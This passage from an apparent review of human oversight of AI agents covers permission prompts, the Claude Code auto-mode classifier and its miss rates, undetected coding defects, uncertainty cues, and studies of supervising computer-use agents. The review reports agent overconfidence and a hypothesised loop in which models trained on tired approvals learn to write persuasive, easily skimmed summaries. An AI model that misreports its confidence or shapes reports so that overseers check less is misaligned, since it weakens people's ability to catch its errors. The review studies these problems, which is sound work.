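Writing rules did not spare participants many decisions, because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at the time. They answered an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved unwanted actions more often than the other groups allowed such actions. Yan compared whole designs and cannot say which feature caused this, but the result suggests that fewer prompts do not automatically lead to more careful answers.

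Independent opinion on auto mode is mixed. In a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval does not keep people safe. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, asks for more independent confirmation, and prefers to limit what an agent can reach. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, partly because it does not check edits to project files. Neither this figure nor Anthropic's 89% measures how often the classifier fails in ordinary use.

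### Who should carry the burden?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that people tire of approving actions, but they blame the way companies design and deploy agents, telling users to check an agent's work but giving them few practical ways to do so. They also apply Bainbridge's point about lost practice to supervising agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" by making people worse at catching errors.

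They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its models using approvals as a sign of good work, a tired person's click counts as a success. The models may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make people check even less.

This position paper reviews other research. Its evidence on skills includes studies of students and of people writing essays with AI, along with complaints from developers. It contains no measurements of how people's supervision of agents changes over months, so the loss of skill is plausible and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

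*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, reaches a similar conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not independent. The report's conditions for useful intervention resemble Sterz and colleagues' epistemic access and causal power. Passi and Singh argue that companies often neglect what the user needs to know, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account of the work. Users then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

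A more useful account comes from the laboratory, where an agent had to classify when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. He could check this at a glance, without reading the agent's log.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers could group related actions for review, offer alternatives at important decisions, and ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them practise without AI, and stop rewarding sheer volume of output. They could also ensure that the reviewer is not the person who benefits from approval. Passi and Singh add that reviewers need time, training and the authority to halt an agent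 or demand another run.

Few of these remedies are supported by evidence from agents, and some would suit a hospital better than the organiser, who works alone and cannot hand her approvals to anyone else. Friction also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Auto mode follows part of their advice by reserving the user's attention for fewer decisions, but it doesn't help her maintain her skills or understand the run when she has to make a decision.

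### A better place to decide

Prompts use up attention that the reviewer may need later. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second system's routine requests leave less attention for a dangerous one, even though the system looks safer. As a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, if reviewers stop 17% of the dangerous actions they are shown after seeing few prompts and 5% after seeing many, a selective system stops more dangerous actions as long as it sends reviewers more than about 30% of them (5 ÷ 17). This assumes that the number of prompts causes the whole decline. Both rates are low, so the prompts have to improve as well as become fewer.

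The content of a permission prompt can make a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four prompt designs with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records. The best design showed the user's restriction, the exact action and a plain statement of the action's consequence on the same screen.

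| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the fuller displays. Half the requests were unsafe, so people would probably be less alert in ordinary work.

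The best design took about twice as long to read as the short description. An operator has time for this if she gets fewer requests. At these speeds, reading 40 of the longer prompts takes 22 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for 100 short ones.

To decide which requests to send her, a designer can sort actions by whom they affect and whether anyone can undo them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show how recoverable an action is. Customers of Anthropic already make a similar distinction. The manager of platform engineering at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, according to Vorwerck. For the organiser, the sorting might look like this:

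| | She can undo it | She cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only her work | Agent drafts the programme and lists its changes | Agent collects permanent deletions of her own files for one decision |
| Affects other people or money | Agent adds rows to the shared spreadsheet, and she reviews them together | Agent asks before it emails a venue or pays a deposit |

Some actions should be impossible without a change of settings. A Claude Code user can tell the agent in conversation not to do something, but the instruction may disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed "deny" rule, which works like an interlock in a plant.

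The email to venue B belongs in the bottom right of the table. A pending-review surface could present it as follows:

| Part of the request | What the organiser sees |
|---|---|
| Her instruction | Find three venues for 80 people on 14 May, under £6,000 each, and enter them in the spreadsheet |
| Proposed action | Email venue B and ask it to hold the date |
| Consequence | Venue B receives a request in her name, which she cannot recall |
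| Evidence | The £5,100 price comes from a 2024 brochure; the current price page failed to load three times |
| Not checked | Current price, capacity, whether the date is free |
| Choices | Send it; ask for the current price first; edit the email; contact nobody yet |

When her instruction appears beside the proposed action, she can see that she never asked the agent to hold a date. The evidence should link to the brochure itself, and the software should take these facts from its record of events instead of asking the agent to summarise them. Hossain and colleagues built their display on such a record and marked where evidence was missing.

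The choices let her correct the action, much as she could correct a plan. She would probably ask for the current price first. If she could only answer yes or no, she would have to approve a doubtful email or refuse it and hope the agent guessed why. The agent may leave out the best option, though, so she also needs a space to write her own instruction.

Permission requests from all four runs should appear in one place, outside the individual transcripts. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a workplace chat channel for a person to review.

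A company can test its own review interface by planting known errors, called "canaries", to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's dangerous prompts worked the same way. A company would learn more from the results than from an approval rate, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could also use to judge staff performance.

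## Errors that raise no alarm, and cues that might reveal them

A permission prompt can stop a risky action, but many mistakes happen during actions that need no permission. An agent that adds up the organiser's invoices wrongly is only reading files and writing a total, as she asked, so its error can easily be a silent defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people find such defects when they work with a coding agent.

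Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks. The agent wrote a function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it or question the agent. Participants could move on only after the code passed automated checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. The experimenters controlled the agent's first version of the code, which was correct in two tasks, failed the checks in two and included a comment explaining the problem, and passed the checks in the other two despite a silent defect.

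### A refund that went missing

One function worked out a member's balance from a list of charges. It had to add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective version treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it. Three simple tests show why somebody could check this code and still miss the error:

| Test | Correct balance | Balance from the defective code |
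|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of £40 | £40 | £40 |
| An approved charge of £40 and a cancelled one of £25 | £40 | £40 |
| An approved charge of £40 and a refund of £40 | £0 | £40 |

Only the third test reveals the defect, but a careful reader could also find it in the code. Nine of the 12 people who received this defect resolved it, the best result for any task. The hardest defect, which one person in 12 resolved, was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The function used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class that ended at ten with one that began at ten.

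Overall, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than accept the passing checks, but much of what they did could not have exposed the defect.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
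| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

Asking the agent to "check" its code, without naming a risk, counted as a general check. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, which the function was supposed to treat alike. When the participant tried mixing them, the function failed. For the organiser, asking the agent whether the programme is right would be a general check, while looking up the slot that one speaker asked for would be a targeted one.

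Skill in Python helped. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but recognised more of the defects. The improvement could come from practice as well as the feedback, but it gives companies a reason to tell reviewers what they missed.

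### The short-lived effect of a visible failure

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users, one of whom said that an invented article had "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some support to this account. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because the second group had six people and the two groups faced different mixes of tasks. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. But participants who had not yet encountered a visible failure in that half of the session resolved 39% of the silent defects. If a failure only made people alert for a while, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Perhaps a success right after a failure is unusually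 reassuring, or perhaps the 9% is partly bad luck. The published counts and percentages also differ by one on the number of defects people resolved after a failure, which matters in a group of 11.

Other evidence suggests that people hand over more control as they gain experience with a system. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, showed 56 people, mostly engineering students, seven AI answers to questions about videos. After each answer, participants said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully. The odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each task, even after adjustment for participants' reported trust. The study did not measure whether participants acted on these intentions.

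### Why activity, gaze and confidence were poor signs

A reviewer's confidence would do little to help a company detect careless reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants gave 34 of the 43 solutions with unresolved defects a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half, their average confidence was 4.30 for defects they resolved and 4.12 for those they did not. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem among 86 Python programmers who judged assertions, which are statements of what must be true when code runs. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, but were about equally confident in both. Explanations in ordinary language brought no overall benefit.

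Typing rate and cursor distance did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones either. Participants spent a larger share of the time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they missed one (43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by their keystrokes could therefore underrate careful ones.

They also spent longer on the tasks where they resolved the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. But some of that time went on repairing the code, so a long session may result from finding a defect as well as help people find it.

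Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. Across the whole group, people who resolved a defect shifted their gaze less often. But among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, one of the main measures reversed and the rest showed no reliable difference. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the outcomes either.

The most useful self-report was participants' rating of their own thoroughness, which averaged 4.14 when they resolved a defect and 3.49 when they did not. People use the scale differently, so a rating was informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. An interface could ask "Did you check this as carefully as usual?", but a reviewer who expected her manager to read the answer would have a reason to say yes.

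### What makes a cue calibrated

Operators often do not know when to look harder, so an uncertainty cue might direct them. A numerical cue is calibrated if it matches how often the work is right. For example, if an agent rates each of 100 runs as 80% likely to be correct, about 80 should be correct. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that predicted they would succeed at 77% of their tasks but succeeded at 22%.

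A calibrated cue can still be useless. Suppose that 10 of 20 runs are correct. A cue that gives every run a 50% chance of being correct is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the operator no reason to open one run before another. Another cue might give ten runs 80%, of which eight are correct, and the other ten 20%, of which two are correct. This cue is also calibrated, but it lets the operator start with the runs rated 20%, which are more likely to contain errors.

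*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows how easily a cue to a model's average success rate can be mistaken for a cue to which outputs are wrong. The paper uses the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the forecast (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. One model solved 46% of a set of programming tasks, and its confidence scored 0.459. Standard statistical adjustment improved this to 0.248, but a forecast of 46% for every program would get the same score (0.46 × 0.54). The adjusted confidence reflected the model's average success rate and contained almost no information about which programs were wrong.

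They also compared 17 measures of uncertainty taken from generated programs. Given one failing and one passing program, the best measure for each model and set of tasks would rate the failing one as riskier about 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four models were small and open, so the exact figures may not apply to today's leading agents.

### Hedges and percentages

The simplest cue is a hedge, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". A model may hedge unprompted, or the designer can instruct it to. A hedge is calibrated if its wording matches the odds that the claim is true. If the designer intends "probably" to mean 75%, about 75 of every 100 prices that an agent marks "probably current" should be current. Older models hedged too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which models stated an average confidence of 94% across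 tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were.

People respond to hedges. In a 2024 experiment, "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but". In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 observers rated an AI's messages in one of five versions. They rated the AI's likelihood of being correct at 78 out of 100 when the wording was generic and 56 when it was hedged. This lower rating is useful only if the hedges appear mostly on wrong answers, because operators will learn to ignore the hedges if an agent hedges everything.

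A percentage is more precise, and designers usually get one by asking the model. When and how they ask can matter. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking an agent to look for bugs produced the best calibration.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no uncertainty cue. The others saw one percentage score for the whole answer, a percentage score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

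| Cue | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer, of 5 | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

No cue made people measurably more accurate. The single score and the step scores did make them less confident, which may be a good thing when people are often wrong.

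The step scores had a worse effect. People who saw them clicked a link for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% among people who saw no cue, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the scores alone. The organiser might also rely on scores alone if a display rated each step of the venue run. If the price of venue B had a score of 90%, she would have less reason to open the brochure.

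### Highlighted words

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes. A display can show these probabilities as shading, so that a word the model gave a 70% probability is shaded as 30% uncertain. If the shading were a calibrated guide to errors, about 30 of every 100 such words would be wrong.

However, the probability concerns the choice of the next word. A model may split the probability between "cheap" and "inexpensive" while being right about the price, or assign a high probability to "£5,100" when copying it from an old brochure. On one set of tasks, Rathnasuriya and Yang found that a model assigned its words a slightly higher average probability in incorrect programs (0.956) than in correct ones (0.943).

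In the medical experiment, shading made people agree with the AI more often. Some participants found it useful for deciding what to check. But a mostly unshaded answer may look as though somebody has already checked it.

Designers can try to highlight choices that change the meaning. An earlier study cited in *HiLDe* (2025) found that highlighting by probability alone gave programmers no advantage. *HiLDe* describes a code editor that also takes into account how much an alternative would matter and explains the difference. In the class-merging function, such an editor might mark "less than or equal to" and explain that "less than" would keep back-to-back classes separate. This would help only if the model rated the alternative as plausible enough to flag.

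### Assumptions, repeated runs and questions

The percentage of relevant entries in a list of assumptions is a poor measure of the list's quality, because the list can leave things out. Suppose an agent made ten choices that mattered, and its list has four entries, three of which matter. The list is 75% relevant but covers only 30% of the choices. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that some users of Magentic-UI distrusted very short lists because they might be incomplete.

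*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar cue during the run. Its side panel, called Sidecar, uses a second model to read the agent's trace and output and list decisions that the user's request left open. Each entry links to its evidence. Sixteen people used agents to make videos or web applications with and without the panel. Six discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one said the list had found "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about".

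With the extra involvement, median mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. What people found relevant also varied. A designer who had deliberately left the algorithms to the agent did not want to review them, and asked instead where it had got its fonts and spacing. The study did not measure how many errors people caught, so its evidence is more about awareness than accuracy.

Disagreement between repeated runs may reveal an error even when the agent expresses no doubt. The software runs the same task several times and compares the results. If eight of ten runs give the same price, the agreement is 80%. The cue is calibrated if answers with that much agreement are right about 80% of the time. *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs* (2024) used the similarity of repeatedly generated programs to decide which code to show developers.

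Rathnasuriya and Yang found that this cue's value varied. On one set of tasks, a measure of disagreement could pick out the failing program 70% of the time for one model and 57% for another. Still, running the task again can reveal instability that an agent does not report. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent read data analyses and estimated how often a repeat would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated only moderately with the repeats' actual results when the data contained a real effect (0.34, where 1 is perfect), and less when there was no effect (0.18).

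Repeated runs can share a mistake. If ten runs all find the same 2024 brochure, they will all give the same wrong price. Repeated runs also multiply the cost, and the organiser can't let ten agents email venue B just to compare the results. *U-Lens* (2026) includes inconsistencies among the cues that researchers have explored with users, but a user warned that two answers differ still has to find out which is right.

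Clarifying questions can prevent some of these errors. The agent considers the possible ways of carrying out a request, and asks when the choice between them matters and the request doesn't specify one. Suppose a question takes the organiser one minute to answer and a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes of her time. Asking saves time on average if the agent's chance of guessing wrong is more than 5%. This rule works only if the agent's estimate of that chance is calibrated. An agent that estimates 2% when the true chance is 30% will carry on without asking.

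One participant in the Magentic-UI studies discovered the assumption about residency through such a question. But unlike other cues, each question stops the run and adds to the operator's queue.

### When more reasoning makes an answer more persuasive

An agent's stated reasoning can also reveal uncertainty, but recent experiments give little support for showing more of it. Pu and colleagues cite research by Fernandes and colleagues in which verbose reasoning traces could impair people's performance and left them poor judges of how well they had done.

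The harm may come as much from the persuasive effect of reasoning as from its length. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes decisions in which people had a relevant fact that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with an extensive one, so shortening the reasoning made almost no difference. Readers who already agree with an answer may also not examine the reasoning closely. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning was flawed.

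*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared ways of presenting reasoning traces, some of which contained inserted errors. Adding structure did not consistently improve people's evaluations.

Changing the content looks more promising. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured "false trust", the share of answers people believed that were wrong. Reasoning traces and explanations led people to judge more of the answers right. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. For venue B, the points against might be that the price comes from 2024 and that nobody has confirmed the date. An agent can include these points only if it has registered them.

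### Errors the agent has not noticed

Most of these cues can miss an error that the agent hasn't noticed, even when the agent reports honestly. If an agent believes that it placed every speaker correctly, it has no reason to hedge, lower its confidence, list an assumption or ask a question.

Suppose that 10 of 100 finished runs are wrong and the agent has noticed a problem in four of those 10. If it flags only those four, every warning is accurate, but six of the 96 unflagged runs are still wrong. An unflagged run therefore has about a 6% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for all runs. If the operator stops checking runs because they have no warning, she will miss all six errors.

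Unnoticed errors can also spread. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents could complete most requests individually but only about half of the chains. Once somebody had verified the agents' code, it was nearly as good a base for later work as human code. The chains failed because agents built on mistakes they had not noticed. Agents asked to review work could barely tell correct work from incorrect work.

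Some checks do not depend on the agent's account:

| Error | What the agent might report | A check that doesn't rely on its report |
|---|---|---|
| Venue B's price is out of date | An assumption, if it noticed the brochure's date | Compare the date on the source with today's date |
| Two speakers are in the wrong slots | Nothing, if it misread their emails | Compare the programme with the emails |
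| The code ignores refunds | Nothing, if it misunderstood refunds | Enter a charge and an equal refund |

The automated checks in *Looks Fine to Me* did not rely on the agent's opinion, but they still passed every silent defect because they never tested the relevant requirement. A display that showed "checks passed: approved and cancelled charges; not tested: refunds" would give the reviewer a better idea of what to try. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that systems highlight untested requirements, but they did not test the idea.

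Somebody also has to write the checks. An agent can do it, but if it misunderstood refunds when writing the function, it may repeat the misunderstanding in its test. Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that people will struggle to notice this. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) adds that testing everything by default creates work that many tasks do not justify, and that less experienced developers report the most difficulty reviewing agents' output.

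The organiser could check a sample instead. Suppose the conference has 24 speakers and two are in the wrong slots. If she checks the slots of six randomly chosen speakers against their emails, she has a 45% chance of finding at least one mistake. With 12, the chance rises to 76%. If she finds one, she knows to check the rest, but even if all six slots are correct, she still has good reason to doubt the other 18.

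## When and how people step in: studies of computer-use agents

The organiser can find misplaced speakers after the agent has finished, but by then other work may depend on the programme. Stepping in during the run can keep an error from spreading. Researchers have studied such interventions mostly with computer-use agents, which use the same screen, pointer and keyboard as a person. These agents can fill in and submit a form within seconds, so the operator has little time to recognise a mistake and act.

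### Fewer problems or better corrections

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies differ in *delegation structure*, meaning how the person and the agent divide the work, and *engagement level*, meaning how much the person takes part while the agent works.

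The venue run can illustrate the dimensions, though the examples here are not the study's own four designs. The organiser could agree a whole plan with the agent or hand over one step at a time, which would change the delegation structure. In either case, she could follow every action or wait for the agent to call her, which would change her level of engagement.

The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people were exposed to problematic actions than on whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as strongly.

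Prevention can still be worth a great deal. The harm that remains depends on two things:

uncorrected actions = problematic actions × share that the operator fails to correct

Suppose an agent takes 40 problematic actions in 100 runs and the organiser corrects half of them, leaving 20. If agreeing a plan first cuts the 40 to 20 and she still corrects half, 10 remain. A plan can settle a choice before the agent reaches it. If the organiser's plan had said to record only current prices, the agent would have had less reason to use the brochure.

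The weaker result for correction may also have a statistical cause. If planning removes the obvious problems, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, so people's success rate could stay flat even if they supervised better.

No strategy came out best on every subjective measure. Trust differed most clearly, and the differences depended on context. Chen and colleagues also found that giving people a control was not enough to make them use it. People also had to recognise that a risky moment called for their judgement. A stop button looks the same while an agent scrolls through a page as it does just before the agent submits a form, so the display has to show which moment is risky.

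### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Some websites deliberately make risky moments hard to recognise by using "dark patterns", design features that manipulate users, such as an already ticked box that shares their data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. They asked 22 people to complete eight tasks alone and to supervise OpenAI's Operator, an early commercial computer-use agent, on the other eight.

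Participants supervised recordings of Operator. One panel showed the agent's plan in text, and another showed its actions. Participants could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. Because they were watching recordings, everyone saw the same agent behaviour, but nobody could take over and correct a step.

| Manipulation | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when supervising |
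|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Average across all 16 tasks | 72% | 85% |

The averages in the bottom row are calculated from the published rates. Tang and colleagues report that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised, but their table shows improvement in only 10. In four others, everybody avoided the manipulation in both conditions, and in the remaining two, the supervisors did worse. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

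The improvement is relative to people working alone, so it also does not show that supervision made the agent safer. In an earlier test on the same websites, Operator avoided 11 of the manipulations without help and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five, which are the ones in the table. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, then in the 11 easier tasks supervisors only needed to accept its actions. On the other five, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone.

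Participants usually objected at the first sign of unexpected behaviour, such as Operator failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and often ended the task. Stopping protected them from manipulations they had not identified, but left the task unfinished. They nearly always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, but otherwise tended to accept its choices.

Supervising also narrowed participants' attention to what the agent was doing. After 66% of supervised tasks, they reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A live view of the agent's browser would show the organiser venues A, B and C, but she would have to look through the search results herself to notice a better venue further down.

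### Four ways of sharing control

People also differ in how they intervene when they have full control. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, collected 400 web sessions in a dataset called CowCorpus. Twenty people each completed ten set tasks, such as finding the trade-in value of a video game, and ten tasks of their own.

In CowPilot, an agent proposes steps and the user can pause it, reject a step or take a different action. In a case study on five websites, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) reported in *CowPilot* that people and the agent together succeeded in 95% of tasks, with people taking 15.2% of the steps. A few well-timed human actions may therefore be enough to rescue many tasks.

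Participants in CowCorpus stepped in for three main reasons. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was repeating an action that did not work. Sometimes it had gone against a preference, which the person might not have stated. People asking for toothpaste, for instance, realised they cared about the brand only when they saw the agent choose another one. And sometimes the agent struggled with a page, such as one with an awkward menu or a CAPTCHA. Some people also stopped the agent before a mistake they expected, especially one they could not reverse.

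To describe people's habits, Guo and colleagues measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took, how far into the task they took them, and whether they gave control back afterwards. They sorted the participants into four groups:

| Pattern | How often people step in | When | What they do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | Let the agent finish |
| Takeover | Seldom | Usually late | Tend to finish the task themselves |
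| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Alternate with the agent |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently give control back |

The boundaries between the groups are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers set their clustering program to find four groups, so it would have returned four however the participants behaved. Twenty people are also too few to show how common each pattern is.

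Sessions for the set tasks averaged just under two minutes. Someone who works collaboratively for two minutes may become hands-off when a run lasts an hour. The organiser's circumstances may also matter as much as her habits, because she cannot alternate steps with four agents while she is on a call.

### Predicting when a person will step in

If software could predict when a person would step in, an agent could ask for help at those moments and otherwise continue. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction at each step, using the record so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action.

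The reported improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% in predicting interventions is in percentage points, measured against untrained versions of the models, which were right at only 24% and 18% of steps. The best trained model was right at 85.3% of steps. A program that never predicted an intervention would have got the same score, because people let the agent continue at 85.3% of the test steps.

A more useful measure is F1, which combines the share of predicted interventions that were real with the share of real ones that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.302, compared with 0.257 for asking at every step. The published scores fit the following counts for the 251 test steps:

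| | Person stepped in | Person let the agent continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted an intervention | 8 | 8 |
| Model predicted none | 29 | 206 |

Half of its requests for help would therefore have been well timed, but it would have missed 29 of the 37 times people stepped in. General models scored no higher on F1, though the ones tested date from 2024 and 2025.

Even a model that perfectly predicted when people step in would be limited as a safety measure, because people don't always step in when they should. If everyone in the training data overlooked an outdated price, the model would learn to continue past it.

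Guo and colleagues also built the predictions into a browser agent, which users rated 36.8% higher on average than the earlier version. Only four of the 16 raters had used both versions, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to a version. The ratings suggest that people like fewer interruptions, but they do not show that the agent asked about the right things.

### How much people watch in ordinary work

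Researchers tell study participants to supervise, but people at work have other things to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The developers set limits before a run, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its finished work. Giving the agent small tasks made live monitoring optional.

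Most of the 17 developers interviewed never looked through an agent's reasoning on their own initiative and relied on ad hoc cues, according to *Human Oversight of Coding Agents in Practice* (2026), a developer's account of the study. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who deliberately chose heavy users, so the interviews cannot establish how common these habits are elsewhere.

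In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller set of interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most reviewed a run after it had finished, while others followed the intermediate steps of ambiguous or risky tasks.

Usage data can show whether people intervene, but not how closely they watch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analyzes millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

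These trends are consistent with each other if people stop approving actions in advance and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Somebody who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once she turns off the approval prompts, she has to interrupt the agent. The rise from one interruption in 20 turns to one in 11 may therefore reflect a change in method rather than in how carefully people supervise.

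The figures have other explanations too. Experienced users may give Claude Code harder tasks, and people who disliked it may have left before their 750th session. Anthropic notes that manual approval was then the default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing the settings to match preferences they already had. The company has since made auto mode the default on several plans, and newer users may behave differently.

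An interruption rate also doesn't count the errors that nobody interrupted. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a type of failure rated it more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible did. Experience may teach people what to look for, but people can report only the failures they noticed, which would make failures seem easier to notice than they are.

Longer runs take more of a person's time to monitor live. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, which a developer can easily watch. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest turns lasted more than forty minutes. The organiser could not do anything else while watching four of those at once.

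### An alarm during the run

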